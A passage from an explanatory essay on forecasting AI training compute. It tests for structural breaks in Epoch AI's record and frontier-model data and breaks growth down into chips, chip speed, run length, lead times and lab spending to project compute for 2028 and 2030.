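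The forecaster doesn't know $\tau$ in advance, so she tries every candidate date. For each one, she fits the lines by least squares and adds up the squared errors. She then keeps the date with the smallest sum. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes this procedure for any number of breaks, following a framework by the econometricians Bai and Perron. The procedure requires each segment to contain a minimum share of the data, because a line fits any two points perfectly, even when there is no trend.

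The models with a break always fit at least as well as one line, since they can reproduce it by setting the change to zero. A fair comparison has to charge them for their flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a penalty:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{SSR}}{n}\right) + k \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, SSR is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of fitted quantities. The model with the lowest BIC wins. For the 14 values of the record series, each extra quantity costs $\ln 14 = 2.6$ points. The kink needs two more than a single line (the change of slope and the date) and the jump needs three. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats a BIC difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong.

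Cross-validation checks the same thing by prediction. The forecaster splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits each model to nine of them and measures its squared error on the tenth, repeating this so that each part is held out once. A model that has fitted noise will predict the held-out points badly. But most of these points lie between points used for fitting, so the method mainly tests how well a model fills gaps and is a weaker test of how well it forecasts past the end of the data.

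A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which models are in the database. Epoch AI drew 1,000 new samples from its list of models, with repeats allowed. It then searched for the best break in each sample and counted how often the break model beat the single line.

### Searching for a date makes false breaks easier to find

If a forecaster tests for a break at one date she chose beforehand, at the 5% level, she has a 5% chance of finding one when growth didn't change. If she tests seven dates and reports the most significant result, that chance rises. It would be 30% if the tests were independent, but they are correlated because moving the break by a year moves only one data point to the other side. The true chance is therefore lower than 30%, but still well above 5%.

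The standard remedy is to compute the test statistic at every date searched, take the largest, and compare it with the values that this maximum takes when there is no break. Casini and Perron trace the idea to a 1960 proposal by Quandt, which Andrews worked out in general in 1993. The threshold depends on the range of dates searched, so a forecaster has to report that range. Someone who tests a single date because the chart appears to bend there has also searched the dates by eye.

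Dating a break precisely is harder than detecting one. With more data, the method can locate a break more precisely as a fraction of the sample, but the error in the date itself does not shrink to zero. Casini and Perron also report that the usual confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. The most accurate alternative sometimes gives an interval that covers the whole sample.

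Their standard results also assume that the errors around the line do not have a unit root, which means that shocks must fade rather than accumulate. The forecaster faced the same choice when deciding whether to treat deviations or increments as exchangeable, and it matters a great deal for the record series.

### Three eras, or two populations

The best-known division of the past into periods is in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which compiles compute estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952.

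| Trend | Systems | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 months |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 months |

The change around 2010 is large and hard to dispute. Compute had been doubling about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, and then it began doubling almost four times as fast. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely alters the growth rates. The change around 2010 is a reason not to extend a series that begins in 2012 to earlier years, but it doesn't help determine whether growth has changed since 2012.

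The third era differs in that it splits models into two groups that existed at the same time. The training compute of regular-scale models kept growing after 2015 at the same pace as before, while a second group, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, appeared two to three orders of magnitude above them. Searching the regular-scale group for a date when growth changed would therefore not detect the split. Sevilla and colleagues say they picked the large-scale models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off, and are not confident in the distinction. They also say the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

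The choice of period can greatly affect the estimated growth rate. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses combined the two groups into one trend and included too few models.

### Epoch's tests on notable and frontier models

For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, none of Epoch AI's tests reliably favoured a break. BIC favoured a single line over the kink by 6.2 points and over the jump by 9.5. The held-out error was nearly the same for all three (3.27, 3.27 and 3.28). The kink beat the single line in 42% of bootstrap samples and the jump in 46%. The best date for both was December 2018, but the 90% interval for the kink ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period.

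Epoch's chi-squared tests gave p-values of 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump, so a forecaster who looked only at significance tests would have reported a break. But the ordinary chi-squared distribution does not account for having searched for the break's date. Epoch also tried hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, and found no robust case for it either. Still, the kink's central estimate was a speed-up to 5.6x a year, and Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

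The result was much clearer for frontier models, the ten largest at each date. Epoch ran the analysis with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of AlphaGo that it considered outliers.

| Data | Trend | BIC relative to one line | Held-out error | Break | Growth after break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | one line | 0 | 0.53 | none | (5.3x throughout) |
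| | kink | −20.9 | 0.51 | Jan 2018 | 4.2x |
| | jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | Aug 2018 | 4.8x |
| With them | one line | 0 | 0.74 | none | (5.3x throughout) |
| | kink | −37.9 | 0.63 | Jan 2018 | 3.3x |
| | jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | June 2018 | 4.35x |

Both break models outperformed a single trend line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, whether or not Epoch included the AlphaGo systems. The result also held for every definition of the frontier from the top 5 to the top 20. Epoch prefers the kink model that excludes the AlphaGo systems, which estimates growth of 4.2x a year after 2018, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. The date of the kink is less certain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

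Winning in every bootstrap sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bootstrap treats each model as a separate draw even though models from the same year are not independent. One unusual year can supply ten data points that all show the same pattern, and some of them will appear in nearly every resample. Cross-validation also supported the kink and the jump much less strongly than BIC did. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink reduced the held-out error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump made it slightly worse. When the two criteria disagreed in this way about Google DeepMind's top models, Epoch used the single line.

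The frontier data probably contain a real change, but the kind of change is much less clear. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, BIC hardly distinguishes the kink from the jump, with a difference of only 1.7 points. Under the jump model, growth after the break is 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.8x to 6.0x that includes the single line's 5.3x. A change around 2018 therefore does not necessarily mean that growth has been much slower since. Across the four versions with a break, the later growth rate ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, which produces a sixfold difference in projected compute after five years.

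Lohn had already reported a slowdown, using Epoch's data as of November 2023. He kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder and found that a line with a change in slope fit better than a straight one, by 32 BIC points. Using the Akaike criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. That figure is conditional on the data and on his sampling rule, which depends heavily on individual record-setting models. If the compute listed for one of them is far too high, the 10% threshold rises too and excludes ordinary large models from later years. Epoch AI similarly points out that his definition of the frontier is more sensitive to outliers than its own.

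### The AlphaGo estimates

The difference between 3.3x and 4.2x comes entirely from two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They lay so far above everything else in 2017 that growth looked faster before them and slower after them. They no longer lie far above the rest in Epoch AI's table of 428 models, which lists AlphaGo Master at $3.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at $6.5\times10^{20}$. A year earlier, Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

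Earlier estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were hundreds of times higher than the present ones. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* names AlphaGo Master among the first models to exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP, which is about 300 times its present figure. Sevilla and colleagues cite Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With today's figure for GPT-3, that implies about $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, more than 300 times its present figure.

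So someone revised the estimates, but Epoch AI has given no public reason, and its changelog does not mention AlphaGo. The most likely explanation is a change in what the estimates include. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the compute for both systems went into simulating games to generate data. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, each needing roughly one pass through its neural network. Epoch AI's standard formula for learning counts the equivalent of three passes per training example. If the system learned from each position about once, playing the games took around 500 times as much compute as learning from them. Leaving out the games would therefore lower the estimate by about as much as it fell.

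The 3.3x growth rate rests on two estimates that Epoch no longer uses, so a forecaster using the current table should drop it. At their current values, the two systems would still have ranked fifth and tenth at release, but they would not have stood out from the rest of the top ten. The 4.2x rate is closer to what the current data would give, but it also needs a new fit because it uses models only up to May 2024 and other estimates may have changed. Lyzhov's apparent stall also disappears, since the compute estimate for GPT-3 is now nearly 480 times that for AlphaGo Zero. Lohn's result is open to the same doubt unless he removed the two systems.

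However, the lower figures may leave out compute that DeepMind used, in which case they are not simply a correction. If a forecaster counts self-play and puts AlphaGo Zero at $2.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, the model holds the record from 2017 until GPT-3 overtakes it in 2020, and the record series grows 13x a year up to 2017 and 2.6x a year afterwards. If she leaves self-play out, she sees no comparable contrast. The same choice comes up with reinforcement learning for language models, which also generate the answers they learn from. She needs one rule for both, or she may find a break in growth that comes from her own inconsistent counting.

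### Breaks in the record series

The simplest test on the record series compares average growth before and after a date. Splitting the series after 2016 gives 10.2x a year and then 3.5x, which looks like a sharp slowdown. Splitting it after 2018 gives 4.9x and then 4.8x. The two splits differ only in which period includes 2017 and 2018, when the record grew by a third in total.

A full search fits lines to the 14 year-end levels. If each side must have at least four year-ends, the jump can come after any year-end from 2015 to 2021, which gives seven possible dates.

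| Trend | Best break | Sum of squared errors | BIC relative to one line | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | none | 2.74 | 0 | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| Kink | end of 2015 | 1.56 | −2.6 | 10.2x | 3.7x |
| Jump | after 2016 | 1.14 | −4.3 | 10.6x | 4.1x |

The model with a break has a slightly better BIC. Leaving out one year-end at a time and predicting it from the rest gives an average squared error of 0.28 for one line and 0.14 for two lines with a jump after 2016. This comparison is biased toward the jump, because its date was chosen using all 14 points. A bootstrap adds little with so few points, because a typical resample would contain only three of the five year-ends before the break.

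If the forecaster had named 2016 in advance, the jump would have a p-value of 1.3%, assuming independent, normally distributed deviations from the trend. Because she searched seven dates, she can multiply by seven to get an upper limit of 9%. The true value is somewhat lower, since neighbouring dates give similar results. The jump is worth considering, though the evidence for it isn't strong.

The kink also sits at the earliest date the four-point rule allows, which is a warning sign. Allowing three-year segments moves the kink to 2014, with growth of 20x a year before and 3.8x after, and increases its BIC advantage to 5.6 points. The 20x rate is based on just three record values.

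The analysis so far assumes that deviations from the line are independent, so that surprises fade. If surprises accumulate instead, we should compare yearly increments, and the evidence for a break nearly disappears. An exact test measures how often chance alone would produce such a gap. There are 715 ways to choose which four of the 13 increments come first. In 169 of them (24%), the early and late averages differ, in either direction, by at least as much as they do in the real series. Allowing for the choice of 2016 after seeing the data would raise that percentage.

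The break has only a modest effect on the central forecast. Extending the line fitted to 2017–2025 gives $2.8\times10^{28}$ FLOP at the end of 2028, compared with $4.1\times10^{28}$ for the line fitted to all years. In the two-line fit, most of the change around 2016 is a drop in level. If the early line had continued, it would have been 17 times higher than the later line at the end of 2017.

### Shuffling the increments

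A permutation test, also called a shuffling test, can detect patterns in the order of the years other than a break. If the 13 increments are exchangeable, every order was equally likely. A forecaster can therefore choose a measure of pattern, calculate it for the real order, and see how unusual the result is among all possible orders. The test doesn't assume that the increments follow a bell curve.

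One measure is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring increments, which is −0.53 here. Over all possible orders of $n$ increments, its average is exactly $-1/n$, or about −0.08 for these 13 values. The average is slightly negative because the increments that remain after a large one are a little smaller on average. The standard deviation over all orders, which one can calculate without listing them, is 0.24, so the real series is 1.9 standard deviations below the average. On a bell-curve approximation, about 3% of orders would give a value this low.

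A cruder measure allows an exact count. Call a year fast, as in the earlier example, if the record grew by more than half an order of magnitude. The years from 2013 to 2025 then run

fast, fast, slow, fast, slow, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, fast.

This sequence has 11 runs, or unbroken stretches of fast or slow years. Of the 1,716 possible orders of seven fast and six slow years, 58 (3.4%) have at least 11 runs, which is close to the first result. Both results count only patterns that alternate too much. A forecaster who would have been equally interested in clusters of fast years should roughly double both figures.

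The alternation is modest evidence against exchangeable increments. It is consistent with deviations from a trend line fading, but estimation errors could also produce it. A forecaster who takes the alternation seriously has a reason to analyse levels instead of increments, and the evidence for a break after 2016 is stronger in the levels.

Both results depend on one database entry, SNM-skip, which set the 2014 record. Without it, 2015 becomes a fast year, and the series has eight fast years and five slow ones in nine runs. The evidence for alternation disappears, since 21% of the possible orders of those years have at least nine runs. But the evidence for a break becomes much stronger. The first five records then lie almost exactly on a line, and the upper limit on the p-value for a jump after 2016 falls from 9% to 1.3%. A forecaster who reports either test should also give the result without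 SNM-skip.

### Why finding no break does not show that years are alike

A test on 13 noisy increments misses most breaks that would matter. The increments have a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. If growth changed after the sixth year, a forecaster who knew that date would need the rates before and after to differ by a factor of about 12 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. If growth had halved, from 5x to 2.5x a year, she would miss the change nearly 90% of the time, even though it would lower a five-year forecast by a factor of 32.

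A test on levels is more sensitive if deviations from the trend fade. Fitting separate lines to the first and last seven records would usually detect growth rates that differ by a factor of about 2.5. But the same 14 records provide little evidence on whether deviations do fade.

It is more honest to report the range of differences consistent with the data. Splitting the data after 2018 gives average growth rates of 4.9x and 4.8x, but the 90% interval for the ratio of the earlier rate to the later one runs from 0.23 to 4.7. Growth could have slowed almost fivefold or sped up more than fourfold, and the averages could still have come out this close.

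Two periods can also have equal average growth even if growth changed within one of them. The average of 4.9x a year up to 2018 combines four years at 10.2x with two years at 1.15x. Exchangeability also requires the increments to have the same spread in both periods, as well as the same average. Their standard deviation was 0.82 orders of magnitude up to 2018 and 0.49 afterwards. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but if it is real, a forecaster who pools all the years will make her prediction interval too wide, and a test for a change in average growth would not detect the difference in spread.

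Bayesian methods can weigh evidence for "no break" directly, but they face the same shortage of data. In *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026) explain that with ordinary priors, the evidence against a break that never happened grows only with the square root of the number of observations. Four times as many years would make it about twice as strong. The evidence grows much faster with their prior, which gives almost no probability to very small breaks. In one of their settings, a break smaller than one standard deviation of the noise has a prior probability of under 5%. If this setting were applied to the yearly increments, it would nearly rule out in advance any change in growth smaller than fourfold, including the changes a forecaster most needs to know about.

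These tests use only the numbers and their order. Up to 2019, the training compute record moved between vision, language and game-playing systems, but since 2020 every record holder has been a language or multimodal model. This change may be a reason to treat the two periods differently even if their growth rates were identical, or it may be irrelevant to growth. To decide, a forecaster has to look at what caused the growth in each period.

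## Judge from the causes of growth which years are alike

Training compute is the product of a few quantities that researchers can measure separately. A forecaster can therefore ask which of them caused the growth in each year, and whether the same ones will cause growth in the years she is forecasting.

### The factors behind a training run

For any training run,

$$C = N \times s \times u \times T, \qquad N = \frac{S}{p}.$$

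Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, $u$ is utilisation (the share of that speed the run achieves) and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. The number of chips is the spending on them, $S$, divided by the price per chip, $p$.

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, a chip from NVIDIA that performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. The run lasted 72 days, so at full speed the chips would have performed $1.0\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run actually used $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 40%.

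Since the factors multiply, their yearly growth factors do too:

$$g_C = \frac{g_S}{g_p} \times g_s \times g_u \times g_T.$$

On a logarithmic scale they add up, which makes it possible to say what share of the growth each one accounts for.

The most detailed measurements cover the years since 2019. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they started up. Performance grew 2.5x a year, about equally from more chips (1.6x) and faster chips (1.6x). Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, so each dollar bought about 1.3x as much performance as the year before.

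Company-owned machines grew faster, at 2.7x a year, or 3.0x counting the gain from less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip calculate faster. The largest training runs also got 1.4x longer each year. Together these give 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2x a year, the growth Epoch measured for frontier models from 2018 to 2024. The match is partly luck, because Pilz and colleagues calculated that the speed the largest runs needed grew 3.4x a year, which would give 4.8x in total. The difference between 3.0x and 3.4x was not statistically significant.

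Measurements from Epoch AI fill in most of the other rows of this table.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in leading supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.6x | 0.20 |
| Speed per chip in those machines | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.6x | 0.20 |
| Length of run, notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 1.2x | 0.08 |
| Length of run, frontier language models | since 2020 | 1.4x | 0.15 |
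| Utilisation | 22 models | 1.1x | 0.04 |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Computing power of new chips sold | 2023 | about 6x | 0.78 |
| Computing power of new chips sold | since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 |

The rows come from different samples, so multiplying them together may not give the growth of any one series. The utilisation row is the weakest. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models and left the factor out of its own breakdown because it would explain just 7% of the growth.

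Some of these factors have a limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can multiply training compute by at most 2.5. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but only once. Extrapolating a trend from years when such a factor was rising assumes the rise will continue indefinitely.

### Spare capacity before 2018

Epoch AI suggests that frontier growth slowed around 2018 because developers had used up the compute they could easily add. Once they realised that larger neural networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but growing clusters of chips. Going beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP then took large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is "not confident in this explanation".

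The record for training compute is consistent with this explanation. It reached $6.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP in 2016 and was still below $10^{22}$ at the end of 2018. The number of chips in large runs also grew at an unremarkable pace after 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google run on 800 chips in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B's 16,384 in 2024, which is growth of about 1.5x a year.

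But large machines existed. At the start of 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with a peak of about $3.5\times10^{18}$ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it could in principle have repeated the record training run of 2018 in roughly two hours. Summit was built for scientific research, and AI companies had no commercial reason yet to pay for something similar. So money and access probably limited training runs in those years more than hardware did. Pilz and colleagues found that several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, though they warn that their data for those years are thin.

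On either reading, part of the growth up to 2016 came from putting existing chips to a new use, which developers could do only once. But this explanation is somewhat suspect because Epoch proposed it after seeing the slowdown.

### Longer runs and their limit

A company that wants the best possible model on a given launch date faces a trade-off. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but it then has to use older algorithms and chips. Suppose that algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate $r$ per year. A run of $T$ years that ends on the launch date then achieves something proportional to

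$$T\,e^{-rT}, \quad \text{which is largest at} \quad T = \frac{1}{r}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x. That makes $r = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.40$, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If frontier runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

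The limit is soft, since under the same formula a company that trained for a full year would achieve only 6% less than it could have. But training past the limit still makes the result worse, so there is no reason to expect growth of 1.4x a year to continue far beyond it.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that 1.4x a year, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to 5/1.4 = 3.6x. Epoch also attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, which doesn't quite agree with the 1.4x figure, since 1.4x is only a fifth of 5x growth on a logarithmic scale. If the true share is a third, growth would fall to 2.9x.

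The slowdown has a modest effect on near-term forecasts. If training compute grows 5x a year until May 2027 and 3.6x a year afterwards, it will grow 72x between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, compared with 125x at a steady 5x a year. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips, if they can get them.

### Lead times

The larger the purchase, the longer it takes to arrive. Epoch AI lists what a laboratory has to wait for at each scale of spending:

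| Main step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

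Epoch estimates in its summary that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, but later in the same analysis it gives a figure of eight months and calls four months plausible.

How much this slows growth depends on when companies plan the next step. A laboratory whose compute grows 4x a year takes 1.7 years for each tenfold increase. If it keeps planning at the old pace but each step arrives a year later relative to the last, a tenfold increase takes 2.7 years and growth falls to 2.4x a year. If each step arrives only four months later, growth falls to 3.2x. But if investors wait to see the returns on each step before paying for the next, the delays add up and growth keeps falling. Epoch expects investors to wait because the sums are so large and the returns so uncertain. It estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as existing trends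 imply.

Events since then count partly against this argument. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as the test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders supplied nearly all of the money, much of it before revenue took off. Lenders did not wait for returns, although a promise from the chip company Broadcom to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt helped. Anthropic's partners are also building five data centres at once with several developers, so the lead times overlap.

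Individual projects can be much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 it expected the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project, but the expected date moved earlier, whereas the lead-time argument would suggest a move later.

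Growth in the largest single sites shows no sign of slowing yet. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Known plans imply slower growth of about 2.2x a year, from the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is a lower bound, because another site built as fast as Colossus could still overtake Hyperion.

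### Chip supply and laboratory spending

In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the computing power of new AI chips grew about 6x. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5x a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

The surge in 2023 makes the choice of years matter as much here as it does for training compute. Epoch AI finds that the installed computing power of NVIDIA chips has grown 2.3x a year since 2019, and that of chips from all designers has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. The second figure covers more companies, but it also spans fewer years, so the surge affects it more.

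The growth rate since 2024 is consistent with the growth in buyers' spending. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year, so growth of 2.5x a year in computing power implies that spending grew about 1.7x a year. The large cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year.

The leading laboratories are growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the increase in OpenAI's computing power over that period at 17x, because the chips also became more efficient.

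A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while others still have chips it can take over. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x, they would use 80% of it within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5x a year, in line with new chips, they would reach 80% in three years, at the end of 2028. Other large developers would be competing for the same chips, so the two labs could run out of chips to take over sooner.

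After that, 4x growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A forecaster can therefore assume that the laboratories will still be outgrowing the industry in 2027, but would need a separate argument to assume the same for 2031.

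### The share that goes to one run

The record series counts only final training runs, but a company also needs chips for experiments, smaller models and running finished models for customers (inference). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs, and in 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between research and inference. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, but GPT-5, released that year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

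According to the news site Transformer, developers held back from much larger training runs for two reasons. First, such a run would have tied up a company's chips for months, and most companies would have had to connect data centres in different places, which is less efficient. Second, developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models, including further training for reasoning.

The same flexibility can keep training compute growing after total compute slows down. Epoch AI expects that laboratories could sustain 5x growth this way for another one to two years. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows 2.5x a year and its runs get 1.4x longer each year. Training compute then grows 3.5x a year, and the share of chips in the largest run has to grow 1.43x a year for growth to reach 5x. If the largest run starts with half of the laboratory's chips, it would be using all of them in two years.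 If it starts with a tenth, that would take more than six years. The laboratory may not want to do this, because it can't use the chips it moves to the largest run for customers or experiments.

In 2026 safety concerns also began to interrupt training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards.

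At 5x growth a year, a two-week delay reduces training compute at any given date by about 6%, and a six-month delay reduces it by more than half. Companies can recover some of that loss because new chips keep arriving during a pause and the next run can use them. The effect on the record also depends on whether the paused company would have set it. The pauses matter more because they make earlier years less comparable. Published reasons for growth or stagnation before 2026 do not include anything like them, so no earlier year shows how large the effect could be.

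### A procedure for grouping years

A forecaster can turn this material into a judgement about which years to treat as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, in four steps:

1. Name the causes of growth, going through the factors one by one so that none is missing.
2. Mark the years in which each cause was active, using evidence other than the record series.
3. Take two years with the same causes and ask whether learning their dates would still change the forecast. If it would, the list is missing a cause.
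4. Ask which causes will be active in the target years, and look for past years that share them.

The second step needs outside evidence, such as chip sales, reported cluster sizes and building times, because the argument would otherwise be circular. If she calls 2017 and 2018 a period of scarce hardware only because the record barely rose, she can't then use the slow growth as evidence that the period was different.

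The years 2021 and 2022 illustrate the third step. In both, developers trained on dedicated clusters, runs were getting longer, and companies could buy chips within months. A forecaster who knew these conditions but not the date would hardly change the growth forecast after learning which of the two years it was. By 2024, companies also had to use their training chips to serve hundreds of millions of users, so learning whether the year was 2022 or 2024 would change the forecast unless the list of conditions already included competition from inference.

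With too many causes, every year becomes unique and there is nothing left to average. A reasonable rule is to keep a cause only if it would noticeably change the forecast for the target date. Longer training runs add 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. That is too little to see against the typical scatter of 0.63 in the yearly increments, and no break test on 13 increments could detect that runs had stopped getting longer. But over five years, longer runs add 0.73 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5.4, so they belong on the list.

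Sometimes she can correct for a cause instead of discarding the years that had it. If runs stop getting longer in 2027, the years from 2020 to 2025 are still useful for forecasting 2029 once she divides their growth rate by the 1.4x that came from longer runs. This assumes that the other factors would have grown at the same pace if runs had not lengthened. Developers may have bought fewer chips because they could train for longer, in which case the correction is too large.

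### Four periods in the record series

The table applies the first two steps to the record series. Its entries for the early years are the least certain, because most measurements of hardware and run length begin in 2019 or 2020.

| | 2013–2016 | 2017–2019 | 2020–2024 | 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | probably large | probably running out | little | little |
| Source of chips | small clusters, rented or already owned | first large dedicated clusters | purchases of tens of thousands | purpose-built data centres |
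| Typical lead time | close to zero | months | about 6 months, rising | 1 to 3 years |
| Length of runs | slow growth | slow growth | 1.4x a year | 1.4x a year until about 2027 |
| Competing uses for chips | few | few | many from 2023 | many |
| Growth of the record | 10.2x a year | 2.5x a year | 3.4x a year | 10x (one year) |

The years 2013–2016 differ most from the present. If spare capacity explains much of the growth in those years, a forecaster has good reason to leave them out, and would even if the record had grown at the same rate then as it did later.

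The years 2017–2019 are harder to place. Judged by the causes of growth, they fit better with the later years, because the largest training runs had already reached the scale at which developers needed dedicated clusters. The record barely grew in 2017 and 2018, then DeepMind's AlphaStar raised it more than tenfold in 2019. The low growth is the only evidence that 2017 and 2018 were a separate period of stagnation, and two small increases in a row are common in such an uneven series.

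The surge in chip sales in 2023 explains the record set in 2025 better than it explains the record's 19-fold growth in 2023, so it is weak evidence that 2023 was a special case within 2020–2024. The surge was mainly in NVIDIA's H100s, and Google trained the record model of 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on chips of its own design. xAI set the 2025 record after filling Colossus with H100s and their successors. A chip sold in one year often affects the record a year or two later, so the forecaster shouldn't match causes to increments by calendar year alone.

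The last period contains a single increment, which is not enough to estimate a growth rate, so a forecaster has to use data from earlier years. The natural choice is 2020–2024. In both periods, companies use dedicated clusters, training runs get longer, and labs grow faster than the rest of the industry. The main difference is lead times, which companies have largely worked around so far.

There is also a serious case for keeping all 13 years together. Each time one source of growth ran low, developers found another, moving from spare capacity to dedicated clusters, then to longer runs, and then to outside lenders. On this view, the causes are interchangeable, and the pressure to scale up persists as they change. The average growth rates before and after 2018, 4.9x and 4.8x a year, are at least consistent with this. But developers have found only three or four replacements, and nothing guarantees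 the next one. Someone who pools all the years should be able to name a likely replacement for longer runs.

### What the groupings imply for 2028 and 2030

Starting from the record of $5.0\times10^{26}$ FLOP at the end of 2025, the defensible groupings give these central forecasts, each based on the average yearly increment:

| Years treated as alike | Growth per year | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
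|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 4.85x | $5.7\times10^{28}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| 2020–2025 | 4.1x | $3.4\times10^{28}$ | $5.6\times10^{29}$ |
| 2017–2025 | 3.5x | $2.1\times10^{28}$ | $2.6\times10^{29}$ |
| 2020–2025, without longer runs after May 2027 | 4.1x, then 2.9x | $1.9\times10^{28}$ | $1.6\times10^{29}$ |

The forecasts differ by a factor of three for 2028, which is less than the uncertainty around any one of them, and by a factor of eight for 2030.

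The factors can also be used to check the forecasts without relying on past growth. Suppose a company trained a model for 8.6 months at 40% utilisation on the whole of the largest site planned for January 2028, which would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would reach $3.3\times10^{28}$ FLOP and finish just in time to count for 2028. That matches the forecast based on 2020–2025. Reaching the forecast based on all years would take 8-bit arithmetic, several sites working together, or a site that nobody has announced.

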